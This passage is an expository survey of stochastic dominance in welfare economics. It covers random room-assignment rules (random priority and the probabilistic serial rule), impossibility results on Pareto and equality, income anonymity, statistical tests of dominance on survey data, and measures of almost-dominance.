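Concavity requires numerical scales, so Argyris and colleagues coded health from 0 to 4 and treated each step as equal. They offer the value judgements as illustrations, not recommendations. The largest increase in ranked pairs, from 239 to 410, comes from assuming that any step up in income matters more than any step up in education until a person reaches the second-highest of five income levels. Anyone who gives priority to education would reject that assumption and therefore many of the new rankings.

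## How are allocations compared when people rank goods differently?

People may disagree about which goods are better, as well as about how much schooling is worth in income. If one student prefers a quiet room to a large one and another prefers the large one, they share no ranking of outcomes to which dominance could be applied, but it can still be applied separately to each student's own ranking.

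### A personal order on lotteries

Suppose four students have to share out four rooms, a, b, c and d, one each, and cannot pay each other. Each student ranks the rooms without ties. If they draw lots to be fair, each student faces a lottery over the rooms, and a random assignment is the list of these lotteries.

For someone who ranks four rooms a, b, c, d from best to worst, one lottery dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of getting a, of getting a or b, and of getting a, b or c. This is first-order dominance with the person's ranking in place of the number line. Hashimoto, Hirata and colleagues (2014), in *Two axiomatic approaches to the probabilistic serial mechanism*, point out that this gives each person a partial order on lotteries. For example, an even chance of a or c dominates an even chance of b or c, but it neither dominates nor is dominated by getting b for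 certain. Someone who ranks b above a would reverse the first comparison.

As before, a dominant lottery has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that fits the ranking. Three properties build on this, with "sd" standing for stochastic dominance:

- **Sd-efficiency:** no other random assignment is at least as good for everyone, by each person's own ranking, and better for someone.
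- **Sd-envy-freeness:** by each person's own ranking, their lottery dominates everyone else's.
- **Sd-strategyproofness:** by each person's true ranking, the lottery they get by reporting it dominates any lottery they could get by reporting a false one.

The last two guarantee that, whatever utility functions people have, nobody would rather have someone else's lottery and nobody can raise their expected utility by lying.

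An sd-efficient allocation may still allow a change that everyone would welcome given their actual utility functions, because sd-efficiency rules out only changes that everyone would welcome whatever their utility functions. An organiser who knows only the rankings cannot identify such a change. Suppose three people all rank three objects in the order a, b, c, and each has a 1/3 chance of each object. This allocation is sd-efficient, because nobody can get a better lottery without giving someone else a worse one. But suppose a, b and c are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to the first person, and 1, 0.1 and 0 to the second. If the second person gives the first a 1/3 chance of b in return for a 1/6 chance of a and a 1/6 chance of c, the first person's expected utility rises from 0.63 to 0.77 and the second's from 0.37 to 0.50.

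### Two ways to divide the rooms

Random priority, also called random serial dictatorship, puts people in a random order and lets each take their favourite of what is left. Universities often use it for student housing. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed an alternative, the probabilistic serial rule, in *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (2001). It treats each object as a cake, which people eat at equal speed. Everyone starts on their favourite and, when it runs out, moves to the one they like best among those left. The share of a cake that someone eats is their probability of getting that object.

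Bogomolnaia and Moulin compared the rules in a case where students 1 and 2 rank the rooms a, b, c, d, and students 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students 1 and 2, random priority | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Students 1 and 2, serial rule | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Students 3 and 4, random priority | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Students 3 and 4, serial rule | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

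Under random priority, the first two students to choose take a and b. Student 1 gets a by choosing first, which has probability 1/4, or by choosing second after student 3 or 4 has taken b, which has probability 1/6. Student 1 gets b by choosing second after student 2 has taken a, which has probability 1/12. The last two students divide c and d in the same way.

Under the serial rule, students 1 and 2 start by eating room a, and students 3 and 4 start by eating room b. Both rooms run out at time 1/2. Students 1 and 2 then eat c, and students 3 and 4 eat d, until both run out at time 1.

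Under the serial rule, students 1 and 2 see their chance of getting a rise from 5/12 to 1/2, their chance of getting a or b stay at 1/2, and their chance of getting a, b or c rise from 11/12 to 1. Students 3 and 4 gain by the same amounts under their own ranking, so the serial rule's assignment dominates for everyone.

Random priority is ex post efficient, meaning it never produces a final assignment that people would all agree to change. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, student 2 gets b and would prefer a, but student 1 has a and won't swap. If the order is 3, 4, 1, 2, student 4 gets a and would prefer b, but student 3 has b and won't swap. Before the draw, however, student 2 could exchange a 1/12 chance of b for student 4's 1/12 chance of a, and both would gain.

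To find such trades, Bogomolnaia and Moulin draw an arrow from x to y whenever someone who prefers x to y has a positive chance of getting y. The assignment is sd-efficient exactly when the arrows contain no cycle. Under random priority, student 2 creates an arrow from a to b and student 4 creates one from b to a, which makes a cycle. Under the serial rule, arrows run only from a and b to c and d, so there is no cycle.

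Manea (2009), in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship*, used this test to prove that the fraction of possible sets of rankings for which random priority is sd-efficient falls to zero as the number of different objects grows. The loss may still be small, because Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima showed that random priority and the serial rule give nearly the same lotteries when there are many copies of each object, such as places at the same school. Manea replies that this requires far more copies than types of object. In Parag Pathak's comparison using New York City school data, about 50% of students had a better lottery under the serial rule, about 6% had a better one under random priority, and the rest could not rank the two.

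### Envy before and after the draw

The serial rule is sd-envy-free. For any k, each person eats only from their top k objects until the last of these runs out at some time t, so their chance of getting one of them is t. Everyone else eats at the same speed, so nobody else's chance of getting one of these objects can be larger.

Random priority seems just as fair, but it isn't sd-envy-free. An example in Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*, has three people, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ana ranks the objects a, b, c, Ben ranks them b, a, c, and Cleo ranks them a, c, b. Their chances of a, b and c under each rule are:

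| | Random priority | Serial rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Ben | 0, 5/6, 1/6 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 |
| Cleo | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

Under random priority, Ana has a 2/3 chance of getting a or b, while Ben has a 5/6 chance. If Ana likes a and b almost equally and has no use for c, Ben's lottery is worth about 25% more to her than her own. She can't get his lottery by reporting his ranking, because they would then compete for b and she would get b only half the time.

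A simple argument limits the ratio to 2. Each order can be paired with the one in which Ana and Ben trade places. In whichever of the two puts Ana first, she gets something she likes at least as much as what Ben gets in either. Connor and colleagues proved that the exact limit is √2, about 1.41. The ratio is meaningful only if utility has a natural zero, since adding the same amount to the value of every object would bring the ratio closer to 1.

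People may also care about envy after the draw. The serial rule specifies each person's probabilities but not how to draw the final assignment. Kawase, Suksompong and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Envy-Freeness in Random Assignment*, show that the choice of draw affects this envy. If three people all prefer a to b and b to c, the serial rule gives each of them a 1/3 chance of every object. One way to do this is to pick (a, b, c), (b, c, a) or (c, a, b) with equal probability, where each list shows what the first, second and third person receive. The second person then envies the first with probability 2/3. With enough people, a similar rotation can bring this probability as close to 1 as we like.

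Kawase and colleagues require that no person envy any other with probability above 1/2. Random priority always meets this requirement, because in any pair each person chooses before the other in half of the orders. They prove that any sd-envy-free set of lotteries can be carried out by a draw that also meets it, if there are at most three people or at most two different rankings. This covers the four students, for whom one coin toss can assign a and c to students 1 and 2, and another can assign b and d to students 3 and 4.

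### Efficiency, fairness and honesty

Under random priority, people are placed in a random order, and each in turn receives the good they ranked highest among those left. Nobody can affect what the people before them leave, so a person who reports their true ranking gets the remaining good they like most. This holds in every order, so the lottery a person gets by reporting truthfully stochastically dominates any lottery they could get by misreporting.

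Under the serial rule, Ben may gain by lying. If he reports the ranking a, b, c, all three people start on a, which runs out at time 1/3. Ana and Ben then share b until time 5/6. Ben's chances of getting a, b and c are then 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. His chance of b falls from 3/4 to 1/2, but his chance of avoiding c rises from 3/4 to 5/6. If he values b at 1, a at 0.9 and c at 0, his expected utility rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

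Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that no rule always satisfies sd-efficiency, sd-strategyproofness and equal treatment of equals, which requires that people with the same ranking get the same lottery. Random priority satisfies all but sd-efficiency, while the serial rule satisfies all but sd-strategyproofness. A stronger fairness requirement makes the conflict worse. Basteck and Ehlers (2021) show in *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment* that no strategyproof and envy-free rule always gives everyone their favourite when all the favourites differ.

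A rule can also give up equal treatment. Suppose each person already owns one object. In the "top trading cycles" rule, everyone points to the owner of their favourite object, people in a cycle trade, and those who remain repeat the process. Donthu, Roy and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Assignment Rules* that this is the only sd-efficient rule under which nobody does worse than keeping their own object and nobody can raise their chance of getting their favourite by lying. The rule isn't random, so two people with the same ranking can get very different results because of what they owned at the start.

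The conflict is less severe when there are many copies of each object. Manea cites a result from his work with Kojima showing that honest reporting is then always a best choice under the serial rule.

### Is random priority the only rule of its kind?

Random priority satisfies ex post efficiency, equal treatment of equals and sd-strategyproofness. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that it is the only rule with all three properties when there are three people and three objects, and economists long wondered whether this was true in general. In *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, Basteck and Ehlers (2025) disproved the general claim by constructing other rules with all three properties.

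*The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) shows exactly when the three properties determine everyone's probabilities, assuming that people prefer any object to none. The properties do so with two or three people and any number of objects, and with four people and four objects. In all larger cases, including four people and five objects, other rules also satisfy the properties.

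Singling out random priority in general requires a stronger property than strategyproofness. *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck, 2025) uses "probabilistic monotonicity", which requires that the probability of a complete assignment of objects not fall when that assignment moves up in some people's rankings and down in nobody's. Random priority is the only rule that satisfies this property together with ex post efficiency and equal treatment of equals.

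In a 2026 article, Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan instead require that honesty be *obviously* best, so that people can see this without working out what others might do. Random priority meets this requirement when people take turns choosing. Basteck points out that it fails to when people submit rankings in advance and a computer chooses for them, as happens for secondary schools in Amsterdam.

Hashimoto and colleagues show that, when there are as many objects as people, the serial rule is the only rule with a property they call ordinal fairness. Under this property, if someone has any chance of getting an object, their chance of getting it or something better is no higher than anyone else's, with each person judging "better" by their own ranking.

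### How much does random priority waste?

If people can refuse objects, random priority may leave an object unused with some probability even though a person who wants it may get nothing. Suppose four people are to share three objects, a, b and c, with at most one object each, and each person will accept only two of the three. Person 1 prefers a to c, person 2 prefers b to c, and persons 3 and 4 prefer b to a.

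In 4 of the 24 orders, persons 1 and 2 choose first and take a and b, and neither of the others wants c. In 4 other orders, person 1 chooses last and finds both a and c gone. So c is left over with probability 1/6, and person 1 gets nothing with probability 1/6. No single outcome is wasteful, but a different lottery could give person 1 the unused chance of c without changing anyone else's chances.

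Basteck and Ehlers (2026), in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, prove that every ex post efficient and strategyproof rule that treats equals equally must sometimes waste at least this much. With three objects or four people, random priority never wastes more. They also measure how much of an unused object could go to all the people who want it and might otherwise get nothing. The smallest possible worst case by this measure is 1/4, which random priority achieves with three objects. Avoiding the waste in these small problems would therefore mean giving up ex post efficiency, strategyproofness or equal treatment of equals.

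### Preferences beyond expected utility

Stochastic dominance leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked, so an assignment can be sd-efficient simply because dominance can't rank some people's lotteries against the alternatives. One way to rank more pairs is to prefer the lottery that is more likely to give the better object when we draw from both independently. A 60% chance of someone's favourite and a 40% chance of their least favourite then ranks above their second choice for certain. This comparison agrees with dominance wherever dominance gives a strict ranking, but it can produce cyclic preferences, which are incompatible with expected utility.

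*Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) finds that the serial rule does badly by this standard, because another assignment often gives everyone a lottery they prefer. Random priority fails the corresponding test for envy.

Their alternative is a market in probabilities, which Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser had proposed for people who maximise expected utility. Everyone gets the same budget of artificial money and buys chances of getting each object, at prices that make demand equal supply. Nobody envies anyone else, because everyone could have afforded any other person's chances. No other assignment is strictly better for everyone, because each person's part of it would cost more than their budget, and the parts together would cost more than everything for sale.

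Becker and colleagues prove that this works for any continuous and convex preferences. Full efficiency, which also rules out changes that help some people and hurt nobody, can conflict with envy-freeness if preferences are cyclic even between the objects themselves, but the two are compatible for the pairwise comparison described here. Unlike in random priority, people in the market may gain by misreporting their preferences. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that no rule based on people's utility functions can be efficient, strategyproof and symmetric between people.

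### Bundles that dominate, but that nobody wants

Similar conflicts arise without any lotteries when people divide goods such as apples and bananas. Suppose that Ana's utility is twice her number of apples plus her number of bananas, while Ben's is the reverse. Write each bundle as (apples, bananas):

| | Ana | Ben | Each person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (10, 2) | (2, 10) | 22 |
| After | (3, 11) | (11, 3) | 17 |

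The bundles after the change dominate those before it, because we can pair each new bundle with an earlier one that is smaller in both goods. By the multidimensional comparisons of countries, the change would therefore be an improvement. Yet both Ana and Ben are worse off, because each now holds mostly the good the other prefers.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, prove that whenever at least two people have different tastes, no transitive ranking of all allocations can both respect this kind of dominance and satisfy the weak Pareto principle. Under that principle, a change is better if everybody strictly prefers it.

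An obvious response is to blame anonymity, since the example relies on ignoring who holds which bundle. But Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that the conflict remains without it. They replace it with a very cautious principle of equality, which approves of a transfer only if the donor has more of every good than the recipient, both before and after. Here is an example with the same tastes:

| Allocation | Ana | Ben | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
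|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (23, 4) | (27, 16) | 50 | 59 |
| 2 | (24, 9) | (26, 11) | 57 | 48 |
| 3 | (16, 27) | (4, 23) | 59 | 50 |
| 4 | (11, 26) | (9, 24) | 48 | 57 |

Allocation 2 is at least as good as 1, because Ben gives Ana 1 apple and 5 bananas in the move from 1 to 2 and still has more of both than she does. Allocation 1 is better than 4, because both people prefer it. Allocation 4 is at least as good as 3, because Ana gives Ben 5 apples and 1 banana in the move from 3 to 4 and still has more of both than he does. Allocation 3 is better than 2, because both people prefer it. Together, these rankings form a cycle.

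The total amounts of the goods differ between the first two allocations and the last two. Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that the transfer principle and Pareto are compatible when the totals are fixed and there are only two people, but the two principles conflict again when there are three or more people.

Keeping the Pareto principle requires judging a change by more than the bundles alone. In one approach, Fleurbaey and Trannoy fix a reference stock of goods and find the largest multiple of it that people could divide efficiently so that no one gets a smaller bundle than anyone else and no one is better off than they are now. This multiple measures the value of the current allocation. The measure satisfies weak Pareto but depends on the choice of reference stock.

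Anyone who keeps dominance must sometimes overrule everybody's preferences. Fleurbaey and Trannoy think this can be reasonable when there is no reliable information about preferences, as with postgraduate education in countries where it has no market, or when preferences shouldn't count, as with the sale of kidneys by the poor. The comparisons of child deprivation in Vietnam and Mozambique are easiest to defend on the ground that reliable information about preferences is missing.

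### Counting everyone's income equally

Anonymity can apply to incomes instead of bundles, so that people with different tastes can still buy what they like. *Income Anonymity* (Eden and Mota Freitas 2023) uses the principle that swapping incomes does not change social welfare when everyone faces the same prices. It combines this with a Pareto principle that covers changes in both prices and incomes and treats a change as neutral if everyone is indifferent to it.

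If people's tastes differ, at most one social ranking satisfies both principles. For example, suppose Ana always spends a quarter of her income on wine and Ben always spends half. If the price of wine rises 16-fold, Ana needs twice her income to be as well off as before, because 16 to the power 1/4 is 2. Ben needs four times his, because the square root of 16 is 4.

1. By Pareto, incomes of 100 each at the old price are as good as 200 for Ana and 400 for Ben at the new price.
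2. By income anonymity, that is as good as 400 for Ana and 200 for Ben at the new price.
3. By Pareto again, that is as good as 200 for Ana and 50 for Ben at the old price.

A planner who accepts both principles must therefore be indifferent between incomes of (100, 100) and (200, 50), which have the same product.

The same reasoning with a tiny price rise determines the value of extra income at every level. Compensating someone for the rise means paying them in proportion to how much of the good they buy. Let g(m) be the difference between what Ana and Ben would buy with income m. Before the price rise, giving Ana m and Ben m′ is as good as the reverse, so the two must remain equally good after compensation. Compensation leaves the person at m with more in the first case than in the reverse, by an amount proportional to g(m), and the person at m′ with less, by an amount proportional to g(m′).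 For these differences to balance, the value of an extra unit of income at m must be proportional to 1/g(m).

If everyone's purchases grow in proportion to income, so does g(m), and the value of an extra unit of income is proportional to 1/m. Social welfare is then the sum of the logarithms of incomes, which ranks C above B, although dominance of any order leaves them unranked. If people with different tastes all spend any extra income on the same good, g(m) is constant and only total income matters, which ranks B above C. Eden and Mota Freitas estimate from US spending data that the ranking for the US is close to the one given by the sum of logarithms.

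Sometimes no ranking satisfies both principles. For one to exist, the differences g(m) for every pair of people and every good must all lead to the same relative values of income.

Income anonymity follows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that fairness concerns the resources devoted to each person's life, regardless of how much the person benefits from them. Differing needs are a problem for it, as they are for rank dominance. An earlier draft by Eden and Mota Freitas cites Amartya Sen's example of a disabled person who has to pay for mobility that others have for free.

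The result also rules out a separate judgement about how bad inequality is. A planner who strictly prefers incomes of (100, 100) to (200, 50) has to reject one of the three steps. Rejecting the first or third means ranking one situation above another when everyone affected is indifferent. Rejecting the second means caring whether Ana or Ben has the higher income when wine is expensive. Some economists accept this. They convert each person's situation into an equivalent income at fixed reference prices and apply anonymity only to those incomes, but their rankings then depend on which prices they choose.

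## How is dominance tested on data, and what if it narrowly fails?

Economists rarely know everybody's income. They compare surveys, and two samples can give a different answer from the populations they come from.

Suppose that in one large population, a quarter of the people have each of the incomes in A. In a second, the incomes are all 20 higher, except that one person in 10,000 has nothing. The second doesn't dominate the first, because everyone in the first has at least 10. But a survey of 1,000 people from the second has a 90% chance of missing everyone with nothing, and if it does, it will almost certainly show dominance.

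It is just as easy to make the opposite error and miss dominance that exists. B dominates A, but in large samples, B's sample dominates A's only about a quarter of the time. The distributions are the same except for the lowest income, which is 10 in A and 15 in B, so chance decides which sample has the larger share of its people in each of the four income groups. Let d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄ be the shares of A's sample in the four groups, from poorest to richest, minus the shares of B's. B's sample dominates if d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₂ + d₃ are all at least zero. The four differences add up to zero, and every rotation of them, such as d₂, d₃, d₄, d₁, is equally likely. Ties aside, exactly one of the four rotations meets the condition, so the chance is 1/4, and larger samples don't improve it.

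### Two tests with opposite starting points

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it if the data would be very unlikely under it. Most tests of dominance take dominance itself as the null hypothesis. *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance* (Barrett and Donald, 2003) developed such tests for dominance of any order, modelled on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two sample distribution functions. "Consistent" means that the test will almost certainly reject a false claim of dominance if the sample is large enough. These tests are consistent because they compare the whole curves, whereas a test at a few chosen incomes can miss a crossing between them.

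Suppose that everyone's income is 10, 20, 30 or 40, and that we survey 1,000 people in each of two years:

| Income at or below | Earlier year | Later year | Difference | t statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 2.9 |
| 20 | 50% | 48% | 2 points | 0.9 |
| 30 | 80% | 74% | 6 points | 3.2 |

To test whether the earlier distribution dominates the later one, we take the largest gap against dominance, 0.06, and multiply it by √(nm/(n + m)), where n and m are the sample sizes. This gives S = 1.34. If the earlier distribution did dominate, the chance of a result at least this large would be at most about e^(−2S²), or 0.03, so we can reject the hypothesis that it does at the usual 5% level.

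The samples contain no evidence against the hypothesis that the later distribution dominates the earlier one, so the test doesn't reject that hypothesis. But this doesn't establish dominance, because the difference of 2 points at an income of 20 could easily be due to chance.

Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, therefore start from the opposite null hypothesis, that dominance fails. Rejecting this null leaves dominance as the only possibility. The first approach can establish only that dominance fails, while the second can establish only that it holds. Often neither test rejects its null hypothesis. This happens when one distribution is clearly better at some incomes and the two are almost level at others, as in the table.

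### The smallest t statistic

One test of non-dominance uses the t statistic, which divides the difference between two sample shares by its standard error. Let F be the sample distribution function that may dominate, from n people, and G the other, from m people. At income z,

t(z) = [G(z) − F(z)] / √{F(z)[1 − F(z)]/n + G(z)[1 − G(z)]/m}.

In the test that Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh proposed in 1994, we reject non-dominance at the 5% level if the *smallest* t(z) exceeds 1.645. The smallest value in the table is 0.9, so the test is inconclusive. If the same percentages came from 10,000 people a year, the smallest value would be 2.8, and we could conclude that the later distribution dominates.

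Comparing F and G at many incomes doesn't increase the risk of falsely finding dominance, even though multiple comparisons usually do increase the risk of a false finding. If dominance fails, F is really no better than G at some income z. At that z, t exceeds 1.645 by chance at most about 5% of the time, and the smallest t can exceed 1.645 only if the t at z does too.

The 5% figure is an approximation that holds for large samples. Davidson and Duclos improve on it with a bootstrap, which simulates new surveys from a pair of distributions that fit the data as well as possible but just fail to satisfy dominance:

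1. Find the income at which the samples come closest to violating dominance. In the example this is 20, where the shares are 50% and 48%.
2. Reweight the people in both samples so that the two shares there are equal. The pooled share is 49%, so the 500 people at or below 20 in the earlier survey get a total weight of 0.49 instead of 0.50, and the 480 in the later survey get 0.49 instead of 0.48. Those above 20 share the remaining 0.51 in each survey.
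3. Draw a new sample of 1,000 people from each reweighted survey, with replacement, and calculate the smallest t statistic.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the smallest t is at least as large as the original 0.9.

The second step uses the weights that maximise the likelihood of the data, given equal shares at 20. In Davidson and Duclos's simulations, the bootstrap was often much more reliable than the large-sample approximation. The two methods sometimes led to different conclusions on real income surveys, even fairly large ones.

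### Why the tails defeat the test

When incomes can take any value, this test can never reject non-dominance over the whole range. Suppose that the poorest person in either survey is one of the m people behind G. At that person's income, G is 1/m and F is zero, so

t = (1/m) / √[(1/m)(1 − 1/m)/m] = 1/√(1 − 1/m).

This is barely above 1 for any sample of reasonable size, so the smallest t cannot reach 1.645. If the k poorest people all come from that survey, t is only about √k at the kth poorest person.

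A better test statistic wouldn't help. Suppose one distribution dominates another, and we change it so that one person in a billion has less than anybody in the other. Dominance now fails, but a survey will almost never include that person, so a test will find dominance about as often as before. So a test that finds dominance at most 5% of the time whenever dominance fails can't find it much more often when dominance holds.

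Davidson and Duclos conclude that data on continuous incomes can support only *restricted* dominance, over a range that excludes both tails. This is often enough for comparing poverty, since nobody would defend a poverty line close to zero. But restricted dominance guarantees the same ranking only for utility functions that are flat outside the range, so someone who judges a society by its very poorest members learns nothing from it.

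### How often do economists find dominance?

Beach and Davidson (2025), in *Empirically Implementing a Social Welfare Inference Framework*, compared inflation-adjusted Canadian incomes in 2000, 2005, 2015 and 2020. They used census samples of 254,607 to 345,002 adults, leaving out students and anyone with an income below $1,000. For each year they divided women and men into tenths by income and calculated the mean of each tenth.

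They first test whether all ten means could be unchanged. If not, they examine each change separately, with a critical value of 3.25 standard errors to allow for ten comparisons at the 5% level. They conclude that incomes improved in the sense of rank dominance if at least one mean rose significantly and none fell significantly:

| Period | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | Later year dominates | Unranked |
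| 2005–2015 | Later year dominates | Later year dominates |
| 2015–2020 | Unranked | Unranked |
| 2000–2020 | Later year dominates | Later year dominates |

This rule is more lenient than a test based on the smallest t statistic, because it ignores falls that are not significant. The difference doesn't matter here because all ten means rose by more than six standard errors in each of the five cases of dominance.

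Only the top tenth prevented dominance for women between 2015 and 2020. Its mean fell from $148,312 to $142,289 while the means of the other nine rose, which Beach and Davidson attribute largely to government support during the pandemic. The top tenth of men also lost ground over this period. Between 2000 and 2005, men's top tenth gained a great deal, but the mean of their second-poorest tenth fell by $278, a small but significant loss.

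Part of the apparent growth in the top tenth's incomes between 2000 and 2005 is artificial. To protect privacy, Statistics Canada replaces the highest incomes in its public files with standard figures, which it raised considerably between the 2001 and 2006 censuses.

Beach and Davidson also report that men's incomes improved in both unranked periods by the second-order criterion, generalized Lorenz dominance. This appears to be a mistake. The curve's first height is one tenth of the poorest tenth's mean income, so its standard error should be one tenth of that mean's standard error, but their tables show about the same standard error for both. With standard errors a tenth of the printed size, the fall in the curve's second height between 2000 and 2005 is significant. From 2015 to 2020, men's mean income fell from about $69,300 to $67,400, and a second-order dominant distribution can't have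 a lower mean.

Dominance also ranks many pairs of countries. The best-known count comes from *Rank dominance and international comparisons of income distributions* (Bishop, Formby and Thistle, 1991). According to Moore, in *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure*, first-order dominance ranked about 75–78% of the pairs in the study's two international data sets. Second-order dominance raised this only to 82–84%. Bishop and colleagues concluded that much of the second-order criterion's power comes from favoring higher incomes rather than equality. Japan's distribution dominated 16 others but could not be ranked against 9.

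These percentages depend heavily on the countries studied. Bishop, Formby and Smith's *International Comparisons of Welfare and Poverty* (1993) used statistical tests to compare ten Western countries. First-order dominance ranked just over half of the pairs, and second-order dominance added another quarter. Rich countries have similar average incomes, so their curves are more likely to cross. When the comparison covered only low incomes, to study poverty, dominance ranked up to 98% of pairs.

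### Almost dominance

It seems excessive that raising A's best outcome from 40 to 41 stops B from dominating A. Even more frustratingly, a gamble with a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $9 does not dominate a guaranteed $10.

Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed "almost stochastic dominance" in 2002 to deal with such cases. It measures how badly dominance fails by the violation ratio, the area between the two distribution functions where F is on the wrong side of G, divided by the whole area between them:

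ε = ∫ max(F(x) − G(x), 0) dx / ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx.

The ratio is 0 if F dominates G, 1 if G strictly dominates F, and at most 1/2 whenever F has the higher mean. It's easiest to calculate from quantiles. B's average shortfall against C is 2.5 and its average gain is 3.75, which are the two transport costs found earlier. The violation ratio for B over C is therefore 2.5/(2.5 + 3.75) = 0.4.

This number determines how much the slope of a utility function can vary while still guaranteeing that B ranks at least as high as C. B's advantage in expected utility is the integral of the slope u′(x) multiplied by the gap between the distribution functions, C's minus B's. The gap is −1/4 from 15 to 25 and +1/4 from 25 to 40. The utility function most favourable to C has its steepest slope, s, over the first range and its flattest, r, over the second. B's advantage is then 3.75r − 2.5s, which is at least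 zero exactly when s/r ≤ 1.5. So everyone whose utility function has a steepest slope at most 1.5 times its flattest ranks B at least as high as C. In general, the limit on this ratio is (1 − ε)/ε.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for any one person. The square root favours B, and its slope varies by a factor of 1.63 between 15 and 40. The logarithm favours C, and its slope varies by a factor of 2.67 over the same range.

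For B against the altered version of A, the ratio is 1/6, so the limit is 5. For the gamble against the certain $10, the limit is about 98,000. To prefer the $10, someone would have to value a dollar between $9 and $10 at least 98,000 times as much as some dollar between $10 and $1,000.

### The largest chance of doing at least as well

The violation ratio measures amounts. A rival measure, τ, is the highest probability, in any coupling, that F's variable is at least as high as G's. As with the upper sets earlier, it falls short of 1 by the largest violation of dominance, so for numbers

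τ = 1 − the largest value of F(x) − G(x).

No coupling can do better, because under any coupling the probability that F's variable is at or below x while G's is above x is at least F(x) − G(x). The distribution functions of B and C each exceed the other by at most 1/4, so τ is 3/4 in both directions. B is at least as high as C three times out of four if its 20, 30 and 40 are paired with C's 20, 25 and 30, and its 15 with C's other 25. Under the quantile coupling, B is at least as high only half of the time.

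Kamihigashi and Stachurski (2024), in *Partial Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport*, recommend τ as the standard measure of how close a pair comes to dominance. Their article, which first appeared in 2020, derives it from two axioms about any score between 0 and 1 that equals 1 when dominance holds:

- If we can split both distributions so that a fraction λ of one dominates a fraction λ of the other, the score is at least λ.
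- The score is no higher than the largest fraction that we can match in this way (or approach as closely as we like).

The best coupling splits off matching parts of the two distributions, each of size τ, in which the outcomes are in the right order, so the score is at least τ by the first axiom. No larger parts can match, because a monotone coupling of them would put the outcomes in the right order with a higher probability than the best coupling does. The score is therefore at most τ by the second axiom.

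The violation ratio does not satisfy these axioms, even if we subtract it from 1 to make it a score. Suppose two societies are identical except that one person in a hundred is slightly poorer in the first. Under the first axiom, the first society must score at least 0.99 against the second. But every difference between them counts against the first society, so its violation ratio is 1 and its score is 0. Kamihigashi and Stachurski show that two other measures also fail both axioms: the share of test points at which one distribution function is lower, and the length of the range over which restricted dominance holds.

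Whether this counts against the violation ratio depends on what we want to measure. τ depends only on the order of outcomes, so it works for self-reported health and other outcomes without a numerical scale. It also limits losses. If someone's utility ranges from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, choosing B over C lowers their expected utility by at most 1 − τ = 1/4. τ is easy to estimate, because replacing F and G with their sample versions gives 1 minus the largest gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In the two surveys, τ is 0.94 for the earlier year against the later one. The test still rejects full dominance, as it can when the failure is small but the sample is large.

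But τ doesn't depend on the size of losses. A gamble with a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 0 scores 0.99 against a guaranteed 99. It would score the same if the bad outcome were a debt of a million.

Müller and Wiesel add that a threshold for τ does not give an order. For example, suppose that we accept any ranking with a score of at least 3/4, and that everyone's income falls by 10, twice:

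(40, 50, 60, 70) → (30, 40, 50, 60) → (20, 30, 40, 50).

Each distribution scores 3/4 against the one before it, because three of its four incomes can be paired with equal incomes in that earlier distribution. We would have to accept that each step leaves society at least as well off. Yet the last distribution scores only 1/2 against the first, so the relation isn't transitive.

### A transport problem that gives an order

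Müller and Wiesel want a measure for which every threshold gives a consistent ranking. They use the transport cost from earlier, which counts only falls. Let T be the lowest cost of turning G into F, and D the amount by which F's mean exceeds G's. Their coefficient is

γ = T/(D + T).

For numbers, T is the average shortfall and D + T is the average gain, so B's coefficient against C is T/(D + T) = 2.5/3.75 = 2/3. This coefficient, γ, is related to the violation ratio, ε, by γ = ε/(1 − ε), and 1/γ is the limit on the ratio of slopes.

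The relation "γ is at most 0.2" is transitive, as it is with any other bound below 1. This condition means that T is at most a fixed multiple of D. Suppose it holds from G to F and from F to H. The gains in the mean, D, add up exactly, while T from G to H is at most the sum of the T values for the two steps. The condition therefore also holds from G to H.

This argument fails for some earlier transport measures, which square the distances. In an example from Müller and Wiesel, 1% of people lose 1 while 10% gain 1, and then the same 1% lose another 1 while a different 10% gain 1. With squared distances, violations make up 1/11 of the total at each step but 1/6 over both steps together, because a combined loss of 2 counts as 4, while each gain of 1 still counts as 1. Under a threshold of 1/10, each step would pass but the combination would fail.

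Unlike exact dominance, the coefficient is also stable under small changes. Müller and Wiesel prove that changing G by an average distance of e raises γ to at most γ + (1 − γ)e/D. Raising A's best outcome from 40 to 41 changes A by an average of 0.25, and B's mean was 1.25 higher, so γ can rise from 0 to at most 0.2, and it does rise to exactly 0.2.

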